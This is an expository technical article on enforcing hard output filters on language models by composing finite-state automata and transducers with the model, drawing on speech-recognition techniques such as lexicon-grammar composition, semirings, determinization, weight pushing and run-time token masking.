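# Enforcing output filters on language models with finite-state transducer composition

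## Language models, finite automata and output filters

An output filter for a language model consists of a rule about which texts the model may emit and a mechanism that enforces it. For example, a bank might want its customer-service model to avoid every word on a list of slurs, or to fill a date field with only a valid date. One possible mechanism is the finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads one string and writes another. Engineers who build speech recognizers have chained these machines together for decades. Neural language models work quite differently from the older parts of a speech recognizer, so it is not obvious that the technique carries over.

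### Tokens and probabilities

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Most common English words are single tokens, often with the space attached. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts its size on the order of 10,000 to 100,000, while *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives a figure above 100,000 for commonly used models.

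Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These four numbers are the next-token distribution after the phrase. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, shows how they are computed. The neural network computes a score for each token, which can be any real number (here 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5). The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the numbers are positive and add up to one.

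That last step cannot forbid any token. Because *e* to any power is greater than zero, every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every position in the output, however absurd it would be there. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each position, the chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is less than certainty by about one part in four million.

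The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text x that consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

where the bar means "given what came before". In the textbook example the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The last factor belongs to a special end symbol. Without it the formula would give the probability that a text *begins* with x, which is a different quantity. With it, p is a distribution over complete texts, and that is how *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model. (The probabilities of all finite texts add up to one only if the model is certain to stop eventually. Aboulalaâ cites a proof that the usual kinds of model meet this condition.)

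One could write the same formula with characters in place of tokens, but most modern models assign probabilities to strings of tokens, as *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) points out. People nearly always write rules about text in terms of characters, so a good part of the work in building a filter is relating those rules to the model's tokens.

### Decoding

The model supplies only probabilities. Decoding is the general name for the procedures that turn them into text.

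The simplest decoding method is sampling. The decoder draws a token at random according to the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws the end symbol. In practice, developers adjust the distribution before drawing. Dividing the scores by a temperature below one makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, but doesn't reduce any probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 0.95.

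Top-k and top-p sampling aren't output filters in any useful sense, even though they set some probabilities to zero. They remove tokens based on how the model ranks them at each step, regardless of what the tokens spell, so a slur to which the model assigns a high probability survives both.

Other decoders search for a text with a high overall probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and it can easily miss the most probable text. Suppose one first token has probability 0.5 and its best continuation 0.6, while another has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first and produces a text with probability 0.30, although one with probability 0.36 was available. Beam search reduces this problem by extending each of k partial texts by every token in the vocabulary at each step, then keeping the k most probable results. With k = 2, it would find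 the better text in this example. Beam search still isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*.

Beam search works well for tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as speech recognition and translation. It does badly at open-ended writing because the most probable text is often short, bland or repetitive. According to Aboulalaâ, developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. When a decoder searches for the single best text, a filter only has to remove the forbidden candidates, because the order of the others doesn't change. If the decoder samples instead, it also matters how the probability of the forbidden texts is redistributed.

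### Finite automata and regular languages

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, including one start state and some accepting states. Arcs lead from state to state, and each arc is labeled with a symbol. The machine begins in the start state and reads a string from left to right, following an arc labeled with each symbol it reads. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. It rejects the string if it ends in any other state or if no arc matches the next symbol.

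Take an alphabet of just a, b and c, and suppose the rule is that "ab" must never appear. Three states are enough:

| State | What it stands for | On a | On b | On c | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no "ab" so far, and the last symbol was not a | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | no "ab" so far, and the last symbol was a | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | "ab" has appeared | 2 | 2 | 2 | no |

On the string "cbca", the machine starts in state 0, moves to states 0, 0, 0 and 1, and accepts. On "caab", it starts in state 0, moves to states 0, 1, 1 and 2, and rejects. No arc leads out of state 2, so the machine also rejects any longer string that begins with "caab". The current state is the machine's only record of the text so far. That is enough for this rule, which depends on only two facts about that text: whether "ab" has occurred, and whether the last symbol was an a.

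This automaton is deterministic, since each state has at most one arc for any symbol and the machine never changes state without reading a symbol. A nondeterministic automaton may have several arcs with the same symbol leaving one state, or arcs that it can follow without reading anything. It accepts a string if at least one path through the arcs ends in an accepting state. Nondeterministic automata are often easier to write down. For example, an automaton that accepts the strings that *do* contain "ab" can have a start state that loops on every symbol, a second arc on a from the start state to a middle state, and an arc on b from there to an accepting state that also loops on every symbol. When the machine reads an a in the start state, it can either stay there or move to the middle state, from which it can reach the accepting state only if the next symbol is b.

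Nondeterminism makes automata more convenient to use but doesn't let them recognize any more languages. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott showed in 1959 that every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which accepts the same strings. Each state of the deterministic automaton stands for a set of states of the original, so n states may become as many as 2ⁿ. The deterministic automaton is faster to run because it needs only one table lookup per symbol.

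A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts exactly. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in tools such as grep, describe the same sets when written without the extras that many tools have added. All strings without "ab" form a regular language, as do all dates in the format 2026-12-05 and any finite list of strings. The standard example of a language that is not regular is the set of all strings of correctly paired brackets, nested to any depth. An automaton would need a separate state for each possible number of open brackets, and that number has no limit.

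A transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output. Each arc has a symbol to read and a symbol to write, and either may be empty. In a small example from Koo and colleagues, a transducer turns "ab" into "x" with two arcs. The first reads a and writes x, and the second reads b and writes nothing. The output of one transducer can be the input of another, and composition merges the two into a single machine that does both conversions in one pass. In a weighted transducer, the arcs also carry numbers, such as probabilities.

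### What an output filter is

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers nearly everything called a filter. The model's provider chooses a set P of permitted strings. The mechanism is a function f that maps the model's output x to the string the user receives. If x is in P, then f(x) is x. Otherwise, f(x) is some other string in P, such as "I am unable to answer".

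The definition has two parts, a set and a mechanism. It helps to judge them separately because the mechanism can work perfectly even when the set is badly chosen, and vice versa.

The mechanism must first keep every output inside P. A restriction that no emitted output may violate is a hard constraint, but much of what developers do to control models only expresses a preference. One example is the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation. *Large Language Models* quotes from the 1,700-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which includes a sentence to the effect that Claude gives no information usable for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model conditions on this sentence as it does on any other text. The sentence can make a forbidden answer far less likely, but the softmax still gives every token a positive probability.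 Further training has the same limitation. Koo and colleagues note that tuning a model improves its adherence to a formal syntax but does not guarantee it, least of all with small models.

A hard constraint can act at two points. The function f, as Glukhov and colleagues define it, takes a finished text, so the check can use any test, including a second language model that classifies the output, as many existing filters do. But this check detects a failure only after the model has generated the whole text, which wastes the computation. If the interface shows tokens as they arrive, the user has also already read the beginning.

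The alternative is to filter during decoding. Koo and colleagues describe the general method. At each step, the system uses the current state of the constraint to work out which next tokens are valid, rules out the others before the decoder chooses, and then updates the state with the chosen token. Since only the beginning of a text is available at each step, the filter has to test whether *some* permitted text starts this way. That may be very hard for an arbitrary set P. It is easy for a finite automaton, which is the main reason automata are attractive for this job. One checks in advance which states have a path to an accepting state. In the example above, states 0 and 1 have one and state 2 does not, so the filter has to prevent any step into state 2.

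### Which texts belong in P

The choice of P raises a different problem, because some constraints concern wording and others concern meaning. "The output contains no word from this list" is a lexical constraint, which a program can check by searching the output for particular strings. "The output gives no instructions for an illegal act" is a semantic constraint, which concerns what the output means or does, however it is worded. Glukhov and colleagues draw much the same distinction, calling the first kind "syntactic", and warn that a text may satisfy every syntactic criterion and still convey something impermissible. The three-state automaton enforces a lexical constraint perfectly, but nobody has a comparable automaton for instructions for illegal acts.

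Providers who want to filter by meaning often settle for a lexical rule that roughly tracks it. This leads to both over-blocking, which is stopping outputs that should pass, and under-blocking, which is passing outputs that should be stopped. For example, a filter that rejects every text with the word "kill" over-blocks advice on how to kill a frozen computer program and under-blocks a murder plan that avoids the word.

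Under-blocking and over-blocking have both been measured in web filters. Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, tested the filters that British broadband and mobile companies offered to keep adult material away from children. The filters under-blocked between 30% (O2) and 82% (TalkTalk) of the tested addresses and over-blocked between 2% (EE) and 6% (BT). Press reports had already named sexual health advice, charities and addiction-support sites among the pages that filters wrongly blocked. These percentages are for websites a decade ago and cannot be used to estimate error rates for language models. BT's system looked up each requested site in a supplier's lists of categories. Such lookups are very reliable, so the errors more likely came from the lists, which did not match what parents and providers had in mind.

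A hard constraint on a language model can have the same problem. It can reduce the number of outputs outside P to zero even if P is a poor fit for its intended purpose.

Speech recognizers have a hard constraint of this kind built in. Their grammar admits only certain sequences of words, and composition imposes it on everything the recognizer produces. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) attaches transducers to an off-the-shelf pretrained neural model, mainly to convert its output from one kind of unit to another. Converting an output is a less demanding task than forbidding one, and it remains open whether composition can also keep a neural model's output inside P, and for which sets P.

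## How speech recognizers combine a lexicon with a grammar

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text using information about what each speech sound looks like as a signal, how people pronounce each word, and which words tend to follow one another. Since the 1990s, many designers have written each kind of information as a weighted transducer and merged the transducers by composition.

### The four machines

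A recognizer typically measures the sound every 10 milliseconds and stores each measurement as a short list of numbers. Given the whole series of measurements o, it has to find the word sequence w with the highest probability P(w | o). Mohri's textbook chapter *Statistical Natural Language Processing* (2004) starts from Bayes' rule, by which this is the same as finding the w that maximizes

P(o | w) · P(w)

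The first factor is the probability of the recording if someone spoke those words, and the second comes from a language model. Designers split the first factor into stages, and each stage becomes a transducer. The sizes in the table are from a business-news recognizer with a 40,000-word vocabulary, which Mohri, Pereira and Riley (2008) describe in a handbook chapter, *Speech Recognition with Weighted Finite-State Transducers*.

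| Machine | Reads | Writes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (acoustic states) | acoustic states | phones in context | 7,208 acoustic states |
| C (context) | phones in context | phones | 1,525 states, 80,225 arcs |
| L (lexicon) | phones | words | 40,000 words |
| G (grammar) | words | the same words | 1,339,664 states, 3,926,010 arcs |

A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "b" in "bad". An acoustic state is a statistical pattern for part of a phone, and H usually represents each phone as a sequence of three states.

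C accounts for how a phone's sound depends on its neighbors. Its input symbols are phones labeled with the phones before and after them. C checks that these labels are consistent with each other and removes them.

The lexicon L holds the pronunciations. In the handbook chapter's example, "data" is pronounced as "d", one of two vowels (probability 0.5 each), a crisp "t" (0.3) or a flapped one (0.7), and a final vowel that never varies. Each path with a flapped "t" therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The first arc outputs the word "data" and the remaining arcs output nothing.

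For a small task, such as a menu of spoken commands, engineers can write G by hand. For dictation, G is usually an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 2, the machine has a state for each word and an arc for each pair of neighboring words in the training text. Pairs missing from the text go through an extra "back-off" state, from which any word in the vocabulary can follow with a penalty. Such a grammar therefore accepts every sequence of words from its vocabulary, whereas a handwritten grammar can restrict word order as well as vocabulary.

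The composed machine H∘C∘L∘G reads acoustic states and writes words. Pereira and Riley (1996) set out this approach in *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata*. They call their finite-state model of speech "hardly novel", since it is equivalent to one that IBM researchers published in 1983. Their new contribution was to use one general operation, composition, for every stage. Earlier recognizers mostly worked by substitution, replacing each word with its phones and each phone with its acoustic states. Substitution fails when the last phone of one word depends on the first phone of the next, so programmers had to add special code for word boundaries. With transducers, they only had to insert C between two existing machines.

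In 1994, Pereira, Riley and their colleagues at AT&T ran the first large system, a 60,000-word business-news recognizer. It got about 10% of words wrong and took around 500 times as long as the recording. The full composition was too big for them to search directly, so they ran the stages one after another and discarded unlikely candidates in between.

### Costs, probabilities and semirings

If the weights on the arcs are probabilities, the weight of a path is their product. When several paths have the same input and output, their weights are added together. Recognizers usually use negative logarithms of probabilities as weights instead, because long products of small probabilities cause rounding problems. These weights are added along a path. A weight of 0 stands for probability 1, and an infinite weight stands for probability 0.

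With weighted transducers, recognizers normally take the most probable path and ignore the others. Speech engineers call this the Viterbi approximation, and it can change which word is recognized. Suppose two pronunciations of "bad" fit a recording, each with probability 0.3, and one pronunciation of "bed" fits with probability 0.4. Summing over paths favors "bad" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the most probable single path is for "bed". According to Mohri's chapter, the approximation works fairly well in practice.

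Both schemes are examples of a semiring. A semiring is a set of weights with two operations: ⊗ combines the weights along a path, and ⊕ combines the totals of alternative paths. Both are associative, ⊕ is also commutative, and ⊗ distributes over ⊕. There is a zero element, which changes nothing under ⊕ and turns everything into zero under ⊗, and a unit element, which changes nothing under ⊗. The handbook chapter lists four:

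| Semiring | ⊕ (across paths) | ⊗ (along a path) | Zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | or | and | false | true |
| Probability | + | × | 0 | 1 |
| Log | −log(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ) | + | ∞ | 0 |
| Tropical | minimum | + | ∞ | 0 |

The tropical semiring finds the path with the lowest total weight, and the log semiring is the probability semiring with probabilities replaced by their negative logarithms. An ordinary automaton, which only accepts or rejects, uses the Boolean semiring. Since the algorithms rely only on the rules of a semiring, the same program can run with any of the four. The zero element makes hard constraints possible, because if one arc on a path has the zero element as its weight, so does the whole path, whatever its other arcs contribute.

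### The composition algorithm

A weighted transducer T assigns a weight T(x, y) to each pair of an input string x and an output string y. The composition of two transducers is

(T₁ ∘ T₂)(x, y) = ⊕_z T₁(x, z) ⊗ T₂(z, y)

where ⊕_z runs over every string z that T₁ could write and T₂ could read. In the probability semiring this is the usual rule for chaining two uncertain steps: multiply the probabilities of the steps, then sum over everything that might have happened in between.

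The algorithm works on states because there may be infinitely many strings z to try. Each state of the new machine pairs a state from T₁ with one from T₂. The program begins with the pair of start states and looks for arcs out of the first state whose output symbol equals the input symbol of an arc out of the second. For each match, it adds an arc to the new machine with the T₁ arc's input symbol, the T₂ arc's output symbol, and the two weights combined by ⊗. The new arc leads to the pair of states where the two old arcs end. If that pair is new, the program adds it to a queue. A pair is accepting if both of its members are. The program stops when the queue is empty, which must happen because the number of pairs is finite. In the worst case, the size of the new machine is the product of the sizes of the two old ones.

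Suppose T₁ is the result of matching a short recording against the lexicon. It has two arcs from state 0 to state 1, one writing "bad" at a cost of 1.0 and one writing "bed" at 1.5, so on sound alone "bad" is the better guess. The grammar T₂ also has two arcs from state 0 to state 1, and there "bad" costs 2.0 and "bed" 0.5, perhaps because the speaker has just said "I'm going to". Composition starts at the pair (0, 0), finds two matches and adds two arcs to (1, 1):

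| Word | Sound cost | Grammar cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| bed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The recognizer outputs "bed".

The procedure needs one refinement because the lexicon has many arcs with an empty output. In Pereira and Riley's example, T₁ has two such arcs in a row and T₂ has one arc with an empty input. Each of these arcs can be taken alone while the other machine stays in its current state, or an empty arc of T₁ can be taken together with the empty arc of T₂. The composed machine therefore has five routes for a single pair of paths. In the tropical semiring the duplicates only waste space, because the minimum of five equal weights is the same weight. In the probability semiring the duplicates are added together, so a true probability of 0.1 would come out as 0.5.

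A three-state transducer called a composition filter, placed between T₁ and T₂, solves this problem. It filters paths inside the algorithm, not forbidden text. From the filter's start state, the two machines may take empty arcs together. Once one machine has taken an empty arc alone, only that machine may take more empty arcs until the next real symbol, which returns the filter to its start state. Only one of the five routes follows this rule.

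### Deleting a word

If we delete the "bad" arc from the grammar, the "bad" arc in T₁ has no matching arc, so the algorithm builds only the arc for "bed". This has the same effect as giving "bad" an infinite grammar cost, which makes its total cost infinite for any sound cost. If the speaker pronounces "bad" so clearly that its sound cost falls to 0 and that of "bed" rises to 50, the recognizer still outputs "bed", at a total cost of 50.5.

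Removing a word's arc from the grammar is a hard constraint, whereas raising its weight to any finite value only sets a preference that strong enough evidence can override. With a grammar weight of 20, "bad" loses to "bed" in the original recording because its total is 21 against 2, and the lower total wins. But if the sound weight of "bad" stays at 1.0 and that of "bed" rises to 30, "bad" wins by 21 to 30.5.

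The guarantee also holds when the search is imperfect. A recognizer rarely examines the whole composed machine. It usually runs a form of beam search, going through the recording in order and dropping partial paths that score much worse than the best one so far. This can lose the best-scoring path, but any path the search returns is still one the machine contains.

Forbidding a phrase takes more than deleting an arc from an n-gram grammar. Without the arc for "bad" after "very", a path through the back-off state still produces "very bad". The reliable method is to write a separate automaton that rejects every word sequence containing "very bad", like the three-state machine for "ab" in the previous section, and compose the grammar with it. When both machines are acceptors, composition multiplies the weights they give each string, so permitted sequences keep their weight from the grammar and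 all others get zero.

When people say words that a hard constraint forbids, the recognizer outputs the nearest permitted words instead. *Personalized Speech recognition on mobile devices* (McGraw, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2016) measured the resulting errors in a recognizer built at Google that ran entirely on a phone, with a vocabulary of 64,000 words. The test set was about 1,200 recordings of people saying only the name of a contact. Many of the names were missing from the vocabulary, which unintentionally blocked them exactly as a deliberate ban would, and the word error rate was 70.3%. Adding 50 names to the graph for each recording, including the right one, lowered the rate to 38.2%, and also biasing the language model toward contact names lowered it to 17.7%.

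### Making the composed machine faster

Composition produces a correct machine that may be very slow to search. If any of 40,000 words can come next, the composed machine may have 40,000 arcs leaving one state, many of them labeled with the same phone. Determinization merges arcs that leave a state with the same input symbol, so the number of arcs leaving any state is at most the number of phones, around 50 for English.

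When arcs have weights, each new state has to record leftover weights as well as a set of old states. In an example from the handbook chapter, two arcs labeled "a" leave the start state, one with weight 1 to state 1 and one with weight 2 to state 2. The new machine has a single "a" arc with weight 1, which leads to a state that stands for state 1 with 0 left to add or state 2 with 1 left to add. A "d" arc that leaves state 2 with weight 6 therefore has weight 7 in the new machine, and the string "ad" has a total weight of 8 in both machines.

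Weighted determinization doesn't always finish. Suppose states 1 and 2 each have a loop labeled b, with weight 3 at state 1 and weight 4 at state 2. Every additional b increases the leftover weight by 1, so the algorithm creates new states forever. It also fails on a lexicon that contains "read" (past tense) and "red", which have the same phones but different outputs. Engineers prevent this by adding an artificial symbol to the end of each pronunciation, #0 for "read" and #1 for "red", and removing these symbols after the optimization.

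Minimization then merges states whose possible continuations are identical in both symbols and weights. Two states often have the same continuations but with the costs spread differently along them, so the algorithm first moves the weights to a standard position. This step is called weight pushing, and it uses the backward weight of each state q, the total weight of all ways to finish from there:

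d(q) = ⊕ over all paths π from q to an accepting state of w(π) ⊗ ρ(π)

Here w(π) is the weight of the path and ρ(π) is the final weight of the state where it ends. The algorithm replaces the weight w of each arc from state p to state q by

w′ = d(p)⁻¹ ⊗ w ⊗ d(q)

An arc from state p to state q with weight w gets the new weight w · d(q) / d(p) in probabilities, or w + d(q) − d(p) in costs. In probabilities, the initial weight of the start state is multiplied by its d, and each final weight is divided by the d of its state. The d values cancel along a complete path, so its total weight doesn't change. In the probability semiring, the new weights of the arcs leaving each state add up to one.

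For example, a grammar of two-word commands might have "call" (probability 0.6) or "text" (0.4) as the first word and "Ann" or "Bob" (0.5 each) as the second. Deleting "Bob" after "call" leaves a backward weight of 0.5 after "call", 1 after "text", and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 at the start. Pushing changes the weight of "call" to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the weight of "text" to 0.4 × 1 / 0.7, or about 0.57. It also makes "Ann" certain after "call" and moves the factor 0.7 to the start of the machine. Without this factor, the weights form a probability distribution over the three remaining commands, in the same proportions as before. The weight of "call" falls at the first step because fewer words can now follow it. Calculating the backward weights requires access to all the states of the machine, which a neural language model does not provide.

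Pushing helps beam search by separating likely from unlikely paths earlier, so the search can drop the unlikely ones sooner. *A weight pushing algorithm for large vocabulary speech recognition* (Mohri and Riley, 2001) reports speedups of 45%, 550% and 280% on three tasks. The effect depends heavily on the semiring. The handbook chapter recommends pushing with sums over all paths and warns that pushing with the single lowest-weight path can make recognition many times slower, though the explanation it offers is only a conjecture.

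Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit for speech recognition, avoids weight pushing. According to its documentation, the weights in a back-off grammar add up to more than one because some words can be reached both directly and through the back-off state, and so are counted twice. Pushing can fail or do harm in such cases. Kaldi instead performs each construction step so that the sums move no further from one.

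In the business-news recognizer, Mohri and colleagues compared versions of the graph on the same processor, with word accuracy fixed at 83%:

| Graph | Processing time ÷ length of recording |
|---|---|
| C∘L∘G, composition only | 12.5 |
| C∘det(L∘G), lexicon and grammar determinized | 1.2 |
| H∘C∘L∘G, fully determinized | 1.0 |
| the same, compacted and minimized | 0.7 |

Most of the gain, which is about eighteenfold, comes from determinizing the lexicon with the grammar. The final graph has about 5.5 million arcs, only 40% more than the grammar alone. None of these steps changes which word sequences the machine permits.

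Researchers still build such graphs. *IKFST* (2026) combines one with a neural recognizer on graphics processors. *emg2speech* (2025) decodes phones from the electrical activity of muscles, then uses a graph to turn them into words. *LightBeam* (2026) concerns devices that decode speech from brain signals. Its baseline decoder also uses a precompiled graph, with a grammar that scores each word using the four before it. That decoder uses a neural language model only at the end, to help rank the 100 best candidates.

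### Composing during recognition

A precompiled graph takes up a lot of memory, and engineers have to rebuild it whenever the grammar changes. A recognizer can instead compose the transducers as it runs, because each step of the algorithm uses only the arcs leaving one pair of states, so the program can put off building a state until the search reaches it. Pereira and Riley tried this on a 2,000-word task with flight-information queries. The full composition would have had about 6 million arcs, and the search visited around 5% of them for a typical sentence.

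Run-time composition doesn't combine well with determinization. A lexicon built directly from the dictionary outputs each word on its first arc, so the program can immediately check whether the grammar permits it. In a determinized lexicon, words with the same first phones share arcs, and the program can't output a word until the phones have ruled out the others. "Read", "red", "reed", "road" and "rode" all begin with the same arc. If the grammar permits only "read" and "red" at this point, plain composition still builds the path for the vowel of "road", and the program finds only at the last phone that this path leads to no permitted word.

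Allauzen, Riley and Schalkwyk at Google solved this with lookahead. Their program calculates in advance which words are reachable from each state of the lexicon. During composition, it follows a silent arc only if the current state of the grammar permits at least one reachable word. In the example, this blocks the vowel of "road" immediately. To make the check fast, the program renumbers the words so that those reachable from each state form an unbroken range, and stores only the ends of each range. If only one permitted word is reachable, the program outputs it early. It can also apply the grammar weight early, which is weight pushing on a small scale.

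*A Filter-based Algorithm for Efficient Composition of Finite-State Transducers* (2011) tests the benefit of lookahead on a broadcast-news task with a vocabulary of 70,897 words and a grammar of about 10 million arcs. Without lookahead, composing the determinized lexicon with the grammar ran for two hours and exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory. With lookahead it took three minutes, and writing words early reduced this to under two. The paper's lookahead doesn't catch every dead end in every pair of machines. The paper points out that a check that did so for arbitrary machines would amount to doing the full composition in advance.

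In an earlier paper, *A Generalized Composition Algorithm for Weighted Finite-State Transducers*, Allauzen, Riley and Schalkwyk (2009) measured how much run-time composition slows recognition. They ran two recognizers, each with a precompiled graph and with run-time composition, and compared the processing time needed to reach a given error rate. The first recognizer transcribed broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 71,000 words and a grammar of about 8 million n-grams. Run-time composition took about 5% longer on average, and about 10% longer when the search kept more candidates. The second handled spoken search queries, with a vocabulary of one million words and a grammar of about 14 million n-grams. On 14,000 test queries, run-time composition took about 10% longer on average.

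In return, the recognizer needed much less memory. The precompiled graph for spoken queries had 25.4 million states and took up about 1.4 gigabytes, but the search typically visited only 8,000 states per second of speech. The freed memory allowed larger grammars, but going from 15 million to 93 million n-grams reduced the word error rate only from 22.8% to 22.6%.

Run-time composition also makes it practical to give each user a different grammar. A voice assistant should recognize the names in its owner's contact list, but with precompiled graphs a company would have to build and store a full graph for every customer. *Efficient Dynamic WFST Decoding for Personalized Language Models* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's alternative. All users share H∘C∘L, which engineers build and optimize once. The grammar has a placeholder wherever a contact name could occur. At run time,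 the program replaces it with a small machine that contains the user's contacts, 500 on average, and then composes the grammar with the shared part as usual.

Liu and colleagues sped this up by composing in advance the states that involve no personal names and sharing them among all users. On 7,500 recorded commands to call someone, this reduced the median processing time from 0.89 to 0.29 times the length of the recording. Keeping each user's personal states in memory across five consecutive commands reduced it to 0.18. States that depend on the contact list cannot be shared, since one user's permitted names must not become available to another.

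The grammar can also change in the middle of a conversation. In *Composition-based on-the-fly rescoring for salient n-gram biasing*, Hall, Cho and colleagues (2015) take small language models built from the current context and compose them with the main model while the recognizer is running, which shifts the probabilities of particular phrases. Mohri's textbook chapter describes a stricter restriction for spoken-dialogue systems, which can switch off the part of the grammar that covers dates after asking for a location.

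## What changes when the grammar is replaced by a neural model

An engineer can compose a filter with an n-gram grammar in advance because both are finite automata. A neural language model has far too many states for that. The filter can still run alongside the model and block forbidden tokens at each step, but several algorithms that make speech recognizers fast and exact no longer apply.

### From the last few words to the whole prefix

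In an n-gram grammar, only the last n − 1 words affect the probability of the next one:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Those n − 1 words can therefore serve as the state of an automaton. Each state has an arc for every possible next word, weighted by that word's probability. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words and n = 3, there could be 1.6 billion states. Real grammars have far fewer because they keep states only for word sequences that occur in the training text. The business-news grammar in the previous section has about 1.3 million. Composing it with a three-state filter produces at most about 4 million states, which a computer can easily store.

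A neural model conditions on the whole prefix (the prompt and every token generated so far), so two prefixes that end in the same ten words will usually give different next-token distributions. An automaton representing the model therefore needs a separate state for each prefix, which makes it a tree that branches at every token. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural decoder as a weighted deterministic automaton with an infinite state space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prefixes of ten tokens. A model that can read only the last 1,000 tokens has a finite number of states, but that number is around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

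The definition of composition still applies, and each state of the composed machine pairs a prefix with a filter state. If the filter is deterministic, each prefix leads to only one filter state, so the filter removes branches from the tree of prefixes without adding states. A program can't build the whole tree, so it computes only the states along the text it is generating and any alternatives it keeps. Composition with a neural model therefore has to happen at run time, which speech engineers choose to do to save memory.

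### The masking loop

The simplest program of this kind needs a deterministic filter automaton that reads the model's tokens. (People usually write filters over characters, so this requires a conversion.) Before generation starts, the program deletes every filter state from which no path leads to an accepting state. It then sets q to the filter's start state and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the text so far to get a score for every token.
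2. Look up the tokens that have an arc leaving q. If q is an accepting state, add the end symbol.
3. Set the score of every other token to −∞.
4. Apply the softmax and choose a token, by sampling or by taking the most probable one.
5. If it is the end symbol, stop. Otherwise, append it to the text, move q along the matching arc, and return to step 1.

The third step gets around the softmax's inability to forbid anything, because *e* to the power of −∞ is zero. Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth (2019), in *A General-Purpose Algorithm for Constrained Sequential Inference*, write this step as an addition:

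log p̃(y | prefix) = log p(y | prefix) + A(y | prefix)

Here A is the filter's score for the next token y, which is −∞ if y is invalid and a constant if it is valid. A recognizer likewise adds the weights of two matching arcs when it composes a lexicon with a grammar.

Suppose the filter forbids "all the", and the prompt is the textbook phrase "So long and thanks for". At the first step the filter permits every token, and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. If the program draws "all", the filter moves to a state with no arc for "the". Without the filter, "the" would have a probability of 0.77. The mask reduces that to zero, and the softmax scales up the remaining 0.23 to sum to 1, so every other token becomes about 4.3 times as likely.

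Any text that ends with the end symbol is in the permitted set, even if the model gave something else a much higher probability. If a length limit stops generation early, the output is only the beginning of a permitted text. This doesn't matter when the filter only bans certain words, but it does when the filter requires a complete format, such as a date.

The loop adds little work to each step. The mask depends only on the filter state, so the program can compute it once per state and reuse it. According to Koo and colleagues, the operations are simple enough to run on the processor that runs the model, with minimal delay.

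### What the neural model rules out

Speech recognizers save a lot of computation by merging partial texts. With a two-word grammar, "the weather is very" and "my cold was very" end in the same state, because the grammar uses only the last word, "very". If the filter is also in the same state for both, their possible continuations have identical weights, so the search can keep the more probable text and drop the other without losing the best result. A neural model, however, might give "windy" a high probability after the first text and a very low one after the second. The less probable text may have the better continuation, so dropping it could lose the best result.

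Replacing the grammar with a neural model also removes the guarantee of finding the best path. A program can find the best path through a finite machine by storing only the best route to each state, but with a neural model it would have to compare whole texts, whose number grows exponentially with length. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) calls the exact problem computationally infeasible and uses beam search instead.

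Minimization fails for the same reason as merging. It combines only states with identical weighted continuations, which different prefixes hardly ever have. Determinization is unnecessary because each prefix already has exactly one arc per token. An engineer can still determinize and minimize the filter on its own.

Weight pushing requires the backward weight of each state. For a neural model, that is the total probability of all permitted continuations of a prefix, and computing it would require running the model on each one. In the "all the" example, pushing would lower the probability of "all" at the first step, because most of its continuations are forbidden. The masking loop leaves that probability at 0.44, so the loop's output probabilities can differ from those of the model restricted to permitted texts.

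These losses occur because the model depends on the whole prefix, and some other neural models avoid them. A linear-chain conditional random field labels the words of a sentence using scores that depend only on neighboring labels, even if a neural network computes the scores. In *Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages*, Papay, Klinger and Padó (2021) restrict such a model to a regular language in a way that preserves its formal properties. They can therefore train the model with the restriction in place, and they prove that this is never worse than adding the restriction after training.

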